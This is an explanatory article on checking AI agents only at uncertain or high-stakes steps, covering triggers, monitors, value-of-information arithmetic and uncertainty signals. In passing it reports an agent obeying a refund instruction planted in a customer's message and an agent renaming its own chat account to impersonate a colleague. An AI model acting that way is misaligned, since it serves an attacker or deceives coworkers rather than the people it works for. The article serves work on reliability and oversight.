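# Checking AI agents only at uncertain or high-stakes steps

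## What targeted checking is and what it assumes

Targeted checking is a way to make AI agents more reliable without reviewing everything they do. An AI agent here is a language model that uses tools to work through a task, for example by running commands, opening files or filling in web forms, and that chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. Any action can be wrong, so a developer can spend extra effort checking it before accepting it, for instance by sampling the model five times and taking a vote, having a second model score the action, or showing it to a person. Uniform checking does this for every action, while targeted checking does it for only a few, usually those where the model seems unsure or a mistake would do serious harm. Targeted checking is worthwhile only if someone can identify the right actions in advance, and if checking those actions takes less effort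 than uniform checking, makes the agent more reliable, or both.

### One run, step by step

In *Loop engineering*, the AI company Anthropic describes an ordinary run of its coding agent. When asked to create a like button, the agent reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and hands back the result. On a bigger job, it might also push the change to a repository that other programmers use. One cycle of reasoning, acting and seeing the result is a *step*, and the full sequence of steps in one attempt is a *trajectory*. The software that carries out the model's commands and returns the output is called a *harness* or *scaffold*.

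In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 trajectories of coding agents working at a command line. In one, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder whose history the program git keeps. At step 2 the agent issued a command to find the repository and move into it. The move failed, but the command printed nothing, and the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. By step 6 it was committed to working in the wrong folder, and it kept writing pages there without getting any error messages. At step 23 it tried to register the files with git, and git returned an error because the folder was not a repository.

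A one-line status query at step 3 would have produced the same complaint twenty steps earlier. Checking after every step would also have worked, but it would have taken about twenty times as many queries.

### The arithmetic of long runs

Suppose an agent gets each step wrong 1 percent of the time, errors strike independently, and any error ruins the run. Suppose, alternatively, that 95 of 100 steps are perfectly safe and the other five each go wrong 20 percent of the time, so that the expected number of errors is still one per run. The chances of success are:

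$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

$$0.80^{5} \times 1.00^{95} \approx 0.33$$

The totals are close, but the value of a check depends heavily on how the risk is distributed. Suppose a check halves the error rate of the step it covers. If the risk is spread evenly, five checks raise success from 36.6 to 37.5 percent, and it takes a hundred to reach 61 percent. If the risk is concentrated, five checks on the steps that carry it raise success from 33 to 59 percent, while checks on other steps have no effect.

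Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, give a general formula for the concentrated case, $(1-e_{\text{key}})^k (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$, in which $k$ key decisions out of $n$ have a high error rate and the rest a very low one. The formula covers tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time, not agent steps. They assembled it from other people's findings, and they say nobody had yet measured its three quantities together on one benchmark. The formula shows why concentration would matter, but it is weak evidence that agents' errors are concentrated.

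Real runs differ from the simple model in two other ways. First, agents can recover from errors. Zhao and colleagues found that 71 percent of successful runs had recovered from at least one. Second, errors are not independent. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call independent compounding only a useful null model, because failures cluster at particular stages and many agents either do fine or fail completely.

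It is less clear whether agents do better or worse on long tasks than compounding predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 runs by ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 22.2 percent of long tasks, while compounding from its short-task success rate predicted 33.0 percent. The paper attributes such gaps to agents that persist in an error once they have made it. But the average success rate across the ten models fell only from 76.3 percent on short tasks to 50.5 percent on long ones, while compounding predicts about 34 percent for an agent that starts at 76.3. The paper's explanation is also doubtful, because if the average error rate stays fixed, concentrating the errors in fewer runs leaves more runs without errors. A steeper fall than compounding predicts suggests that the steps in long tasks are harder.

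### Trigger, check and response

Every targeted checking scheme has three parts, which a designer can change independently. The *trigger* is the rule for deciding whether a step gets extra work, the *check* is that extra work, and the *response* is what happens after the check.

*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example with an agent that operates a web browser. At each step the model proposes several candidate actions, and the system groups the equivalent ones and counts votes. The trigger is a threshold on how badly the votes split. Below the threshold, the agent takes the most popular action. Above it, the check is a further call to the model, which acts as arbiter and is given the page and the list of candidates. The response is to carry out the action the arbiter picks. Only the arbiter call is targeted. Generating the candidates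 takes the same compute at every step, so a fair comparison with uniform checking has to include the compute used by the trigger.

Replacing the action is the simplest response. Another is *backtracking*, where the agent returns to an earlier point and generates again from there. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which a monitor reviews a finished run before anyone accepts the result, rolls the run back to one chosen step, inserts advice and lets the agent continue. This works in a sandbox, but outside one, restoring the agent's state may not undo the effects of its actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a repository's location. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody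 else and then waited for 81 turns. Rolling back the agent's memory would have left the account renamed.

The third common response is to stop and ask a person, who may have information that neither the agent nor the verifier has (a *verifier* is a model or program that scores a step or a finished answer). People are slow and their attention is limited, so this response needs the most accurate trigger.

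A check can turn a failing run into a success, which is a *recovery*, but it can also turn a successful run into a failure, which is a *disruption*. For example, an arbiter causes a disruption when it overrules a correct majority. Evaluators have to subtract disruptions when they count a scheme's benefits.

### Measuring doubt

Most triggers rest on an *uncertainty signal*, a number computed from the model's outputs that should rise when the model is less sure. The commonest is *token entropy*. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and entropy measures how evenly it spreads them:

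$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If a model assigns 50 percent probability to each of two options, "delete" and "keep", the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. At 90 and 10 percent it is 0.47 bits, at 99 and 1 percent it is 0.08 bits, and at 100 and 0 percent it is zero. Lee and colleagues apply the same formula to the share of votes that each candidate action receives.

The entropy formula does not take into account whether an action is correct. A model that puts 99 percent on "delete" when it should keep the file has an entropy of 0.08, the same as if it were right. A trigger that relies on entropy alone will miss this kind of error, called a *confidently wrong step*. Entropy can also be high when the model has no real doubt about the answer, such as when it splits its probability between "N/A" and "Not found". Lee and colleagues therefore merge equivalent actions before counting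 them.

Four measures describe how good a signal is.

*AUROC* is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) averaged token entropy over whole customer-service runs on retail tasks and got an AUROC of 0.58 for GPT-4.1 and 0.47 for Kimi-K2.5. Even a signal that perfectly separated good runs from bad ones might not show which step to check.

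*Recall* is the share of bad steps that the trigger flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged steps that are bad. A trigger can have high precision and still have low recall. Zhao and colleagues had a monitoring model read the opening part of a run and judge whether the run could no longer be saved. Most of its alarms were correct, with a precision of 82 percent, but its recall was at most 28.8 percent, so it missed more than two thirds of the runs it should have flagged.

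*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often that confidence proves right. Of the steps a calibrated model rates 80 percent likely to be right, about 80 percent are. A signal can rank steps perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example if it gives every good step 0.99 and every bad one 0.98. Ranking is enough to choose the ten most doubtful steps, but deciding whether checking any of them is worth the effort requires calibrated probabilities.

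### Three meanings of "critical step"

Papers on this subject use "critical step" for at least three different things.

The first is the step where the choice matters most, meaning that different actions lead to very different chances of final success. The term has this meaning here unless a sentence specifies another. To find such steps, researchers change the action and see what follows. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, started from failed runs and asked a stronger model for five alternatives at each step. A scoring model picked out the steps where the original action looked poor and an alternative looked good. The original agent then continued from the alternative to the end of the task, and the step counted as critical only if the task now succeeded. Training on these steps required supervision at only 16 percent of all steps. This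 suggests that few steps are critical, but it isn't a full count, because all the runs were failures and any critical step the scoring model overlooked was never tested. *Thought Anchors* (2025) applies a related method to written reasoning. It generates 100 continuations with a given sentence and 100 without it, then measures how far the distribution of final answers shifts.

The second meaning is the step where the first mistake occurs, which also needs defining. In an example from *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund, and the agent complies. The agent decides on the refund one step before it issues the refund command, so the command is not the first mistake. Annotators also differ over whether to mark the earliest fault or the one that determined the outcome. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs its annotating model to prefer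 the earliest of several similar candidates. Wang and colleagues compared the earliest fault that led to the failure with the "decisive" step that human annotators had marked, meaning the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. The two were the same step in 40 of 88 failed runs, while the fault came earlier in 37 and later in 11. A language model identified the faults, with no human agreement figures to support its labels, so the exact split is uncertain, but annotation noise is unlikely to explain all of a gap that wide.

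The third meaning is the step where a check would improve the outcome, which depends on the check as much as on the step. Li, Duan and colleagues define the improvement as a difference in final score, $\Delta_m(\tau,t) = S(\tau^{m,t}) - S(\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the original run and $\tau^{m,t}$ is the same run with correction method $m$ applied at step $t$. They measured it by replaying 1,864 trajectories and trying each of four methods separately at every step but the last, which took about 82,000 continuations.

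The website run shows that the meanings can refer to different steps. The first mistake was at step 2, but a reviewer who saw that command before it ran might well have approved it, since it was a sensible way to find a repository. A check would have been useful just afterwards, when the reviewer could have questioned the empty output. By step 23 the error was obvious and a check could add little. Of the 1,184 failed runs in the study, half had made their decisive error by step 7 and half were past recovery by about step 12, while the median first visible sign of error came around step 16. The models date from 2025 and the timing may differ in newer ones, but a trigger that waits for visible trouble will tend to fire late.

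### Where the idea came from

The problem of spending limited help well is older than language-model agents. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a task by trial and error from rewards. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, let a trained agent advise a beginner, but only a fixed number of times. A trained agent of this kind has a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$: its estimate of the total reward that will follow. They defined the importance of a situation as the gap between its best and worst actions:

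$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the gap is small in an empty corridor and large when a ghost is one square away. Torrey and Taylor compared four rules for when the teacher should give advice. Under early advising, the teacher used the whole budget at the start. Under importance advising, it gave advice only when $I(s)$ passed a threshold. Mistake correcting added the requirement that the student announce its move first, and the teacher gave advice only if that move was wrong. Under predictive advising, the teacher predicted the student's move instead of having the student announce it.

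With 1,000 pieces of advice in Pac-Man, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, importance advising was slightly better than early advising, and mistake correcting was better still. The differences were smaller in Mountain Car, a simpler driving task. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best. This favours rules with a threshold over early advising, which has none. Still, the ordering makes sense, because advice in an important situation is wasted on a student who was about to make the right move anyway.

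The formula came from Clouse (1996), who used it to approximate a learner's confidence. Clouse's learner asked for help when its confidence was low, while Torrey and Taylor's teacher gave help when the gap was large. The rules are compatible because Clouse's uses the student's half-learned values and Torrey and Taylor's uses the teacher's finished ones, but they show that confidence and importance are separate quantities. For a fully trained agent, a large gap would signal both high confidence and high importance.

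Importance advising needs a teacher that already knows what each action is worth. Later researchers often lacked one, or wanted the student to decide when to ask, so they used substitute measures. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) describes the novelty of a situation and the model's uncertainty about it as surrogates for importance.

Uncertainty-triggered checking of language-model agents makes the same substitution. It assumes that the steps with a high uncertainty signal are also the steps where the choice matters, where mistakes begin and where a check would help. Each of these assumptions can fail separately. The signal can be high when two actions are equally good, low when the model chooses a bad action, or high at a decision that the checker can judge no better than the model. Whether the assumptions hold often enough is an empirical question. The replays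 by Li, Duan and colleagues are evidence against the simplest version, because no single signal reliably located the step at which a correction helped.

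## Working out whether a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making only if its result could change what the agent does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to send a parcel to an address it stored sixty days ago. The address is equally doubtful whatever the parcel contains, but the contents determine whether the agent should check it. If the parcel holds printed documents, the agent should send it without checking, because confirming the address is more trouble than the occasional lost parcel. If it holds something valuable, the agent should confirm the address first and not send the parcel if it can't.

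Suppose the address has a 10 percent chance of being out of date, a parcel sent to an old address never comes back, and holding a parcel back costs 10 dollars in delay. A lookup costs 1 dollar and is right 90 percent of the time. It will confirm the address in 82 percent of cases, and the address then has a 1.2 percent chance of being wrong. In the other 18 percent, it will contradict the address, and the address then has a 50 percent chance of being wrong.

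Sending a 50-dollar parcel without a lookup loses 5 dollars on average. Doing the lookup first, and holding the parcel back if it finds a contradiction, loses 3.30 dollars on average: 0.50 from misdirected parcels, 1.80 from delays and 1.00 for the lookup. The lookup therefore saves a net 1.70 dollars per parcel.

The lookup is worth nothing for a 15-dollar parcel. Even if it contradicts the address, sending the parcel carries an expected loss of 7.50 dollars, while holding back costs 10, so the agent should send it whatever the lookup shows. The lookup is also worth nothing for a 1,000-dollar parcel, because sending it even to a confirmed address carries an expected loss of 12 dollars, so the agent should always hold back. With the 1-dollar fee included, looking first is best for parcels worth between about 31 and 720 dollars. Wang and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds generally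 for an imperfect check. As the stakes rise, the best choice moves from acting, to checking, to declining without a check. The middle range disappears if the check is too expensive.

On average, a check doesn't lower the risk of the planned action. In the example, the lookup leaves 82 percent of parcels with a 1.2 percent risk and 18 percent with a 50 percent risk, which averages to 10 percent, the same as before the lookup. The gain comes entirely from the parcels that the agent no longer sends. This is the central idea of information value theory, which Ronald Howard published in 1966: information is worth the difference between the expected result of deciding with it and that of deciding without it.

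Wang and colleagues built a gate that makes this kind of calculation before an agent commits to an action. They tested it on 500 simulated cases at each of three levels of loss, keeping the action and evidence the same. The gate ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 16 percent of the medium ones and 63 percent of the high ones. At the highest level, it let no harmful actions through, while a version that did not account for the size of the loss had a harmful-action rate of 64 percent. The researchers set the losses themselves, but a developer would have to estimate them.

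### The value of checking one step

The parcel calculation has the same parts as the calculation for any other step. Let $p$ be the chance that the step is wrong, $r$ the chance that the check catches and fixes a wrong step, and $L$ the loss that this avoids. Let $s$ be the chance that the check spoils a right step, $D$ the loss that this causes, and $c$ the cost of the check. Then

$$\text{value} = p\,r\,L - (1-p)\,s\,D - c$$

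For the 50-dollar parcel, $L$ is 40 dollars, because holding back a badly addressed parcel saves 50 dollars and costs 10. $D$ is the 10 dollars lost by delaying a parcel needlessly. The formula gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 40 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 1.70, as before. Setting the value to zero and solving for $p$ gives the error rate above which a check pays:

$$p^* = \frac{c + sD}{rL + sD}$$

The break-even rate for the parcel is 2/37, or 5.4 percent. If a check never spoils a step, the rate falls to $c/(rL)$. If a check is free but can spoil a step, and a spoiled step is as bad as an error, the rate is $s/(r+s)$, which is still above zero.

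$L$ can be much smaller than the harm an error would do on its own. If a test at the end of the run would catch the error anyway, $L$ includes only the rework needed to fix it. $L$ is also small if the run will probably fail for some other reason.

Because $p$ and $L$ multiply, the most doubtful step may be the least valuable one to check. Here are three invented steps, with a harmless check that fixes 80 percent of errors:

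| Step | Chance of error | Loss avoided | Value before the check's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording a draft | 20% | 5 dollars | 0.80 dollars |
| Choosing who receives an email | 2% | 200 dollars | 3.20 dollars |
| Deleting an old backup | 0.5% | 5,000 dollars | 20.00 dollars |

A trigger based only on uncertainty would select the draft first, even though the draft is the only one of the three not worth checking at 1 dollar per check. The loss can also depend on how a run fails. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) assigns one value to a verified success and a separate loss to a false pass, which is a wrong result accepted as right. A check that corrects few runs can still be worth its cost if it prevents enough false passes.

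The formula also helps choose between a cheap check and a better one. Anand and Singh (2026) show in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* that, in a simplified pipeline, the stronger check is worth buying only if its extra cost is less than the loss from the extra errors it would catch. Suppose an error costs 10 dollars, a cheap check fixes 80 percent of errors, and a better check fixes 90 percent but costs 15 cents more. If 10 percent of steps contain an error, the better check saves an average of 10 cents more per step, which doesn't cover its extra cost, but at a 20 percent error rate it saves 20 cents more and is worth buying.

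A developer needs estimates of all these quantities. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, suggest starting from the success rates that benchmarks report for each kind of step and updating them as the agent succeeds or fails in use. *Sherlock* (2025) describes a system that injects faults into a workflow to find where the workflow is most vulnerable, then places verifiers there. A developer can also skip the separate estimates and train a gate on the measured benefit of past checks.

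### A fifty-step run

Suppose a run has 45 routine steps, each with a 0.2 percent chance of error, and 5 hard steps, each with a 10 percent chance. Any error ruins the run. Without checks, the chance of success is

$$0.998^{45} \times 0.90^{5} = 0.914 \times 0.590 = 0.54$$

A check that repairs 80 percent of errors cuts the two error rates to 0.04 percent and 2 percent. Checking every step gives a probability of $0.9996^{45} \times 0.98^5 = 0.89$ of finishing without an uncorrected error, and checking only the hard steps gives $0.998^{45} \times 0.98^5 = 0.83$.

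Now suppose each check also spoils 1 percent of the right steps it covers. A checked routine step is right with probability 0.998 × 0.99 + 0.002 × 0.8 = 0.9896, which is lower than the 0.998 it started with. A checked hard step is right with probability 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.971, well above 0.9. The results for whole runs are:

| Steps checked | Number of checks | Success if checks are harmless | Success if checks spoil 1% of right steps |
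|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54% | 54% |
| 3 of the 5 hard steps | 3 | 70% | 68% |
| All 5 hard steps | 5 | 83% | 79% |
| All 50 steps | 50 | 89% | 54% |

If checks do no harm, checking every step is the most reliable option, and cost is the only reason to check fewer. Suppose a successful run is worth 10 dollars and a failed one nothing. At 5 cents per check, the expected net value is 5.40 dollars with no checks, 8.01 with checks on only the hard steps and 6.38 with checks on every step. At 1 cent per check, checking every step yields 8.38 dollars, compared with 8.21 for checking only the hard steps. The two options are equal at about 1.4 cents per check, because the 45 additional checks together raise the success rate by only six percentage points.

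If checks sometimes turn correct steps into wrong ones, checking every step works less well than checking only the hard ones, even if the checks take no extra time or compute. It fixes errors on the hard steps but introduces about as many on the routine ones, so the success rate stays about the same.

The value of targeting also depends on the trigger's accuracy and cost. At 5 cents per harmless check, a trigger that finds three of the hard steps and flags nothing else is worth 6.82 dollars, slightly more than uniform checking, while one that finds only two is worth 6.30 dollars, slightly less. Five checks placed at random would raise success only to about 57 percent. Even a perfect trigger would lose its advantage over uniform checking if it cost more than about 3.3 cents per step.

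A trigger is useful only if it can change whether a check takes place. Anand and Singh compared fixed and adaptive checking in six simulated scenarios with the same average spending. Adaptive checking had no advantage when the signal was uninformative or when the same check was best whatever the signal showed. These simulations test the logic of their model and involve no real agents.

As in the earlier hundred-step example, a few checks achieve little if errors are evenly spread. If all fifty steps have the average error rate of 1.18 percent, five harmless checks raise the success rate only from 55 to 58 percent. Targeted checking is therefore better when errors are concentrated, the trigger finds them, and checks are resource-intensive or disruptive. Uniform checking is better when errors are evenly spread or hard to locate, provided that checks use few resources and do little damage.

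### Inspecting everything or nothing

Factories face the same problem when parts arrive from a supplier. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule in *Out of the Crisis* for deciding whether to inspect them, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule with examples. Let $k_1$ be the cost of inspecting one part and $k_2$ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. Inspecting nothing is cheapest if the fraction of bad parts is below $k_1/k_2$, and inspecting everything is cheapest if it is above. Inspecting only a sample never costs less than the better of these two policies.

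In one of Deming's examples, a television manufacturer paid 0.30 dollars to test each integrated circuit, and repairing a set with a bad circuit cost 30 dollars, so the break-even ratio was 1 percent. Only 0.015 percent of the circuits were bad, so testing them all wasted nearly 30 cents per circuit, or almost 18 dollars on each set of 60 circuits. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 0.25 dollars, and correcting a mistake later cost 500 dollars, so the break-even ratio was 0.05 percent. The error rate was 0.1 percent, so checking every transaction was worthwhile.

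Deming's ratio is the break-even rate $p^*$ for a perfect check, with $r = 1$ and $s = 0$. The rule applies only when the calculation covers a single kind of part, the company tests the final product, and replacements are available. A bad part must always make the product fail that test, and a good part must never do so. The supplier's process must also be in statistical control, meaning that its defect rate varies only by chance around a stable average.

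Agents rarely meet these conditions. Many tasks have no reliable final test, agents sometimes recover from an error without help, and a second attempt at a step may repeat the first mistake. Most importantly, different kinds of steps have different error rates. If a developer can't tell the example's fifty steps apart, Deming's reasoning applies to their average error rate, 1.18 percent. For free checks that repair 80 percent of errors and spoil 1 percent of correct steps, the break-even rate is 0.01/0.81, or 1.23 percent. The two rates are almost equal, which is why checking everything and checking nothing both gave 54 percent. A trigger improves on both by separating the steps with a 10 percent error rate, far above break-even, from those with a 0.2 percent error rate, far below it.

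There is a middle course even without a trigger, because one check can cover several steps. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, analyse an agent that checks its work every $k$ steps and, if it finds an error, returns to the last point that passed. Frequent checks are expensive, while infrequent ones mean redoing more work. If every step has error rate $\varepsilon$ and a check costs $c$ model calls, both small enough that $c\varepsilon$ is far below 1, the best interval is approximately

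$$k^* \approx \sqrt{c/\varepsilon}$$

They tested this on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The error rate was 4.9 percent and each check used the equivalent of 0.874 calls, so the formula gives an interval of about four steps. On 100 new chains, checking every four steps used the fewest calls of the policies that met the reliability target, and one chain failed. In a separate test, 51 of 100 unchecked chains succeeded. The checking program worked out part of each answer without using any calls, which few real tasks would allow.

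Spacing checks evenly also helps locate faults. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) proves that, when all steps are alike, even spacing minimises the worst-case error in tracing a fault to its step. In a test with three checkpoints across 20 steps, even spacing had a worst-case error 40 to 47 percent lower than early, late or random placement. The test measured only how well faults were located, not whether the task succeeded.

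When steps differ, the best intervals between checks differ too. Zhou and colleagues calculate the checkpoints that minimise a person's total time, including the time spent confirming results, searching for the first error and waiting while the agent redoes the work. In their five-step example, the agent's chances of getting each step right are 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 percent. Once the person has confirmed step 1, the best plan is to confirm steps 2 and 3 separately and then not check again until step 5.

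The researchers then tested checkpoints with 48 people supervising a simulated agent. Average time fell from 265 seconds with a single confirmation at the end to 229 seconds with checkpoints. Checkpoints saved about 29 percent of the time when the error came early, but made the task 4.5 percent slower when it came late. An early error wastes more time if left uncorrected because more work depends on it. The comparison used only runs that contained an error. At the accuracy the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have none, so the average saving in use would be smaller.

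### Deciding what to check next

Howard's theory concerned information obtained from outside. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published work applying it to a program's own computations. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates their definition of the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in the decision from doing one more computation and continuing optimally, minus the cost of doing so. When no computation has a positive value, the program should stop and act. The definition fits an agent well because sampling another answer from the model is a computation, querying a database brings in outside information, and both draw on the same budget.

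Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) prove in *Selecting Computations* that an agent following the best policy makes, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For the 50-dollar parcel, an agent that knew which addresses were bad would hold back those 10 percent of parcels and lose 1 dollar on average, while an agent with no information would lose 5. Perfect information is therefore worth 4 dollars, so an agent paying 1 dollar per lookup should expect to make at most four.

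They also show that the value of inspecting an option depends on the alternatives. Suppose option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and inspecting either costs 0.2. B has the higher average, 1 compared with 0. With no other option worth having, only inspecting A can change the choice, because even B's lower value exceeds A's average. If there is also a safe option worth 0.9, inspecting B becomes more valuable than inspecting A, since the chooser would switch to the safe option after a bad result. Similarly, giving an agent a good fallback, such as a person who can take over, can make a previously useless check worthwhile.

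Calculating the best sequence of checks is usually intractable, as *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes, so practical systems approximate it. The simplest approach is to treat each check as if it were the last. Hay and colleagues show that this approach never keeps checking when the optimal policy would stop, but that it tends to stop too early, because it can take two results to change a decision. For example, an agent may need to confirm both the amount and the account before sending a payment. Neither check alone would change its decision, so each appears to have no value.

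One configuration of the gate built by Wang and colleagues let through 17 percent of safe actions when it looked only one check ahead, and 100 percent when it looked two checks ahead. It let through no harmful actions in either case, but average spending on checks rose from 0.06 to 1.21 units with the longer lookahead.

### Whether a free check can do harm

A classical theorem appears to contradict the fifty-step example, in which free checks on routine steps made things worse. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a rational decision maker. If $e$ is the result of an observation, $a$ an action and $U$ expected utility, then

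$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a U(a \mid e) \;\ge\; \max_a U(a)$$

The left side is the expected outcome of looking first and then choosing the best action for each result. It can't be lower than the right side, because the decision maker can always ignore the result and do what it would have done without looking.

*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to uncertain evidence, as long as the decision maker adjusts its beliefs by the right amount. The theorem therefore also covers a noisy checker. Problems arise when a system obeys the checker without weighing how likely the checker is to be wrong.

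Suppose that in the fifty-step run the checker flags steps and replaces their actions. On hard steps, 90 percent of its flags are correct. On routine steps, it flags a real error 0.16 percent of the time and a correct action about 1 percent of the time, so only 14 percent of its flags are correct. A system that accounted for this difference would accept the checker's changes on hard steps and reject them on routine ones. It could check all fifty steps and still succeed 79 percent of the time, the same as if it had checked only the hard ones. A system that accepts every change succeeds 54 percent of the time.

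The harm also depends on what happens after a flag. Zhao and colleagues analyse a system that responds to a rejection by making a fresh attempt and checking that one too. Rejecting a right answer then wastes an attempt but doesn't put a wrong answer in its place. If the checker accepts wrong answers with probability $p_a$ and rejects right ones with probability $p_r$, the odds that an accepted answer is wrong after $t$ checks are

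$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\left(\frac{p_a}{1-p_r}\right)^t$$

If a checker accepts 20 percent of wrong answers and rejects 1 percent of right ones, checking every step once would give the fifty-step run a success rate of about 88 percent. More checks help only if the fraction in brackets is below 1, meaning the checker accepts wrong answers less often than right ones. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that repeated checks make independent mistakes. A checker built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes as the agent, in which case repeating the check adds little.

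Wang and colleagues found that checking before every state-changing action cut an agent's task completion from 35.5 to 11 percent on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone and computer apps. The agent carried out only 55 percent of the safe actions. The share of runs with a harmful action also fell, from 19.5 to 8.5 percent, so checking every such action would be worthwhile if avoiding one harmful run mattered more than completing about 2.2 tasks, ignoring the resources the checks use. With their selective gate, the agent completed 28 percent of tasks and caused harm in 10 percent of runs, which lowers that threshold to about 0.8 tasks. These ratios are rough because each method had only 200 runs, but the selective gate avoided most of the same harm with less than a third of the loss in completed tasks.

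Good's theorem also requires the decision maker to have exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem fails for agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for handling them. Developers often have only imprecise estimates of error rates. If they know that a kind of step goes wrong between 0.5 and 5 percent of the time, and the break-even rate is 1.23 percent, they can't use the formula to decide whether to check it. They have to narrow the range, or compare whole runs with and without the check and count how many it fixes and how many it breaks.

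## Choosing an uncertainty signal

A check is worthwhile only where the chance of error is above the break-even rate, so a developer must estimate that chance at each step, usually from an uncertainty signal. The three main kinds of signal are the probabilities the model gives its tokens, the confidence it states when asked, and the disagreement among several actions sampled at the same step. Oh and colleagues, who use the same three categories, argue that each has a weakness that agents make worse. Many leading models don't expose token probabilities, sampling takes a lot of compute over a long run, and stated confidence has little theoretical basis.

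*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026), a survey built on 120 core papers, also classifies uncertainty by its source. An agent may have an ambiguous request, lack a fact, get bad data from a tool, carry over an earlier error, or trust other agents that share its mistake. These problems need different responses. The agent should ask the user about an ambiguous request, search for a missing fact, and check bad data against a second source. A single score doesn't distinguish between these cases. A score based on the agent's own output may also miss bad data, because an agent can be sure of its next action while relying on a stale search result.

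### Token probabilities

Entropy measures doubt about one token, but a step can contain hundreds, so a developer has to decide which tokens to include and how to combine them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpSeek*, average over everything the agent writes in a step, including its reasoning:

$$\bar{H}_t = \frac{1}{|R_t|}\sum_{x \in R_t} H(x)$$

Here $R_t$ is the text of step $t$ and $|R_t|$ is its length in tokens. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) uses only the tokens of the action.

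Averaging entropy over a whole step can hide an agent's uncertainty about which tool to use. Suppose an agent writes 200 tokens of reasoning and then a 20-token command. It is evenly split between two tools, so the token naming the tool has an entropy of 1 bit, while every other token has 0.08 bits. The average over the command is 0.126 bits, clearly above the 0.08 bits of the other tokens, but the average over the whole step is 0.084 bits, barely above 0.08.

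Taking the maximum gives 1 bit in both cases, but a single odd file name or formatting choice can also produce a high maximum. Using only the first token of the action isolates the choice of tool if the command begins with the tool's name, but it misses doubt about details such as who should receive an email. Any measure limited to the action can also miss a decision the agent made while reasoning. After the agent writes "I'll delete the old backup", the delete command is almost certain to follow, even if the decision was close.

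*Perplexity* is a related measure that uses only the probability $p_j$ of each token the model actually wrote:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \ln p_j\right)$$

Perplexity equals 1 if the model was certain of all $L$ tokens and 2 if it gave each a probability of one half. Calculating entropy also requires the probabilities of the tokens the model didn't write. Bouchard and Chauhan approximated entropy from the five most likely tokens at each position.

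These signals require no extra model calls and are ready before the action runs, but they depend on probabilities that are not always available. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) excluded closed models for this reason. A developer with access to the model's internal activations can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads those activations and needs little enough compute to run at every step. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether probes trained on factual questions can recognise wrong actions in long runs.

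Entropy also rises when an agent is exploring sensibly. Zhang and colleagues found that average entropy separated right from wrong steps with an AUROC of 0.62 while a web agent was gathering information, compared with 0.72 when it gave its answer. The labels were imperfect because a model identified the wrong steps in failed runs and every step of a successful run counted as right.

They then fitted a curve that converts entropy into a chance of error:

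$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \bar{H}_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\bar{H}_t+b)}}$$

They centred their trigger on the entropy at which this chance reaches 50 percent. A developer who knows the break-even rate $p^*$ can use that instead:

$$H^* = \frac{\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - b}{w}$$

For the 50-dollar parcel, $H^*$ is the entropy at which the chance of error reaches 5.4 percent. The labelled steps must have about the same error rate as real use, or the estimated chances will be wrong. The curve must also be refitted for each model. For information-gathering steps, the trigger range was 0.31 to 0.41 for Qwen3-8B but 0.88 to 1.38 for the larger Qwen3-32B.

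### Asking the model

The simplest signal is the agent's *stated confidence*, a number from 0 to 100 that it adds to each step. This takes one extra line of text, works with any model and arrives with the action. However, models tend to give high, round numbers, which can shift with what the listener seems to want.

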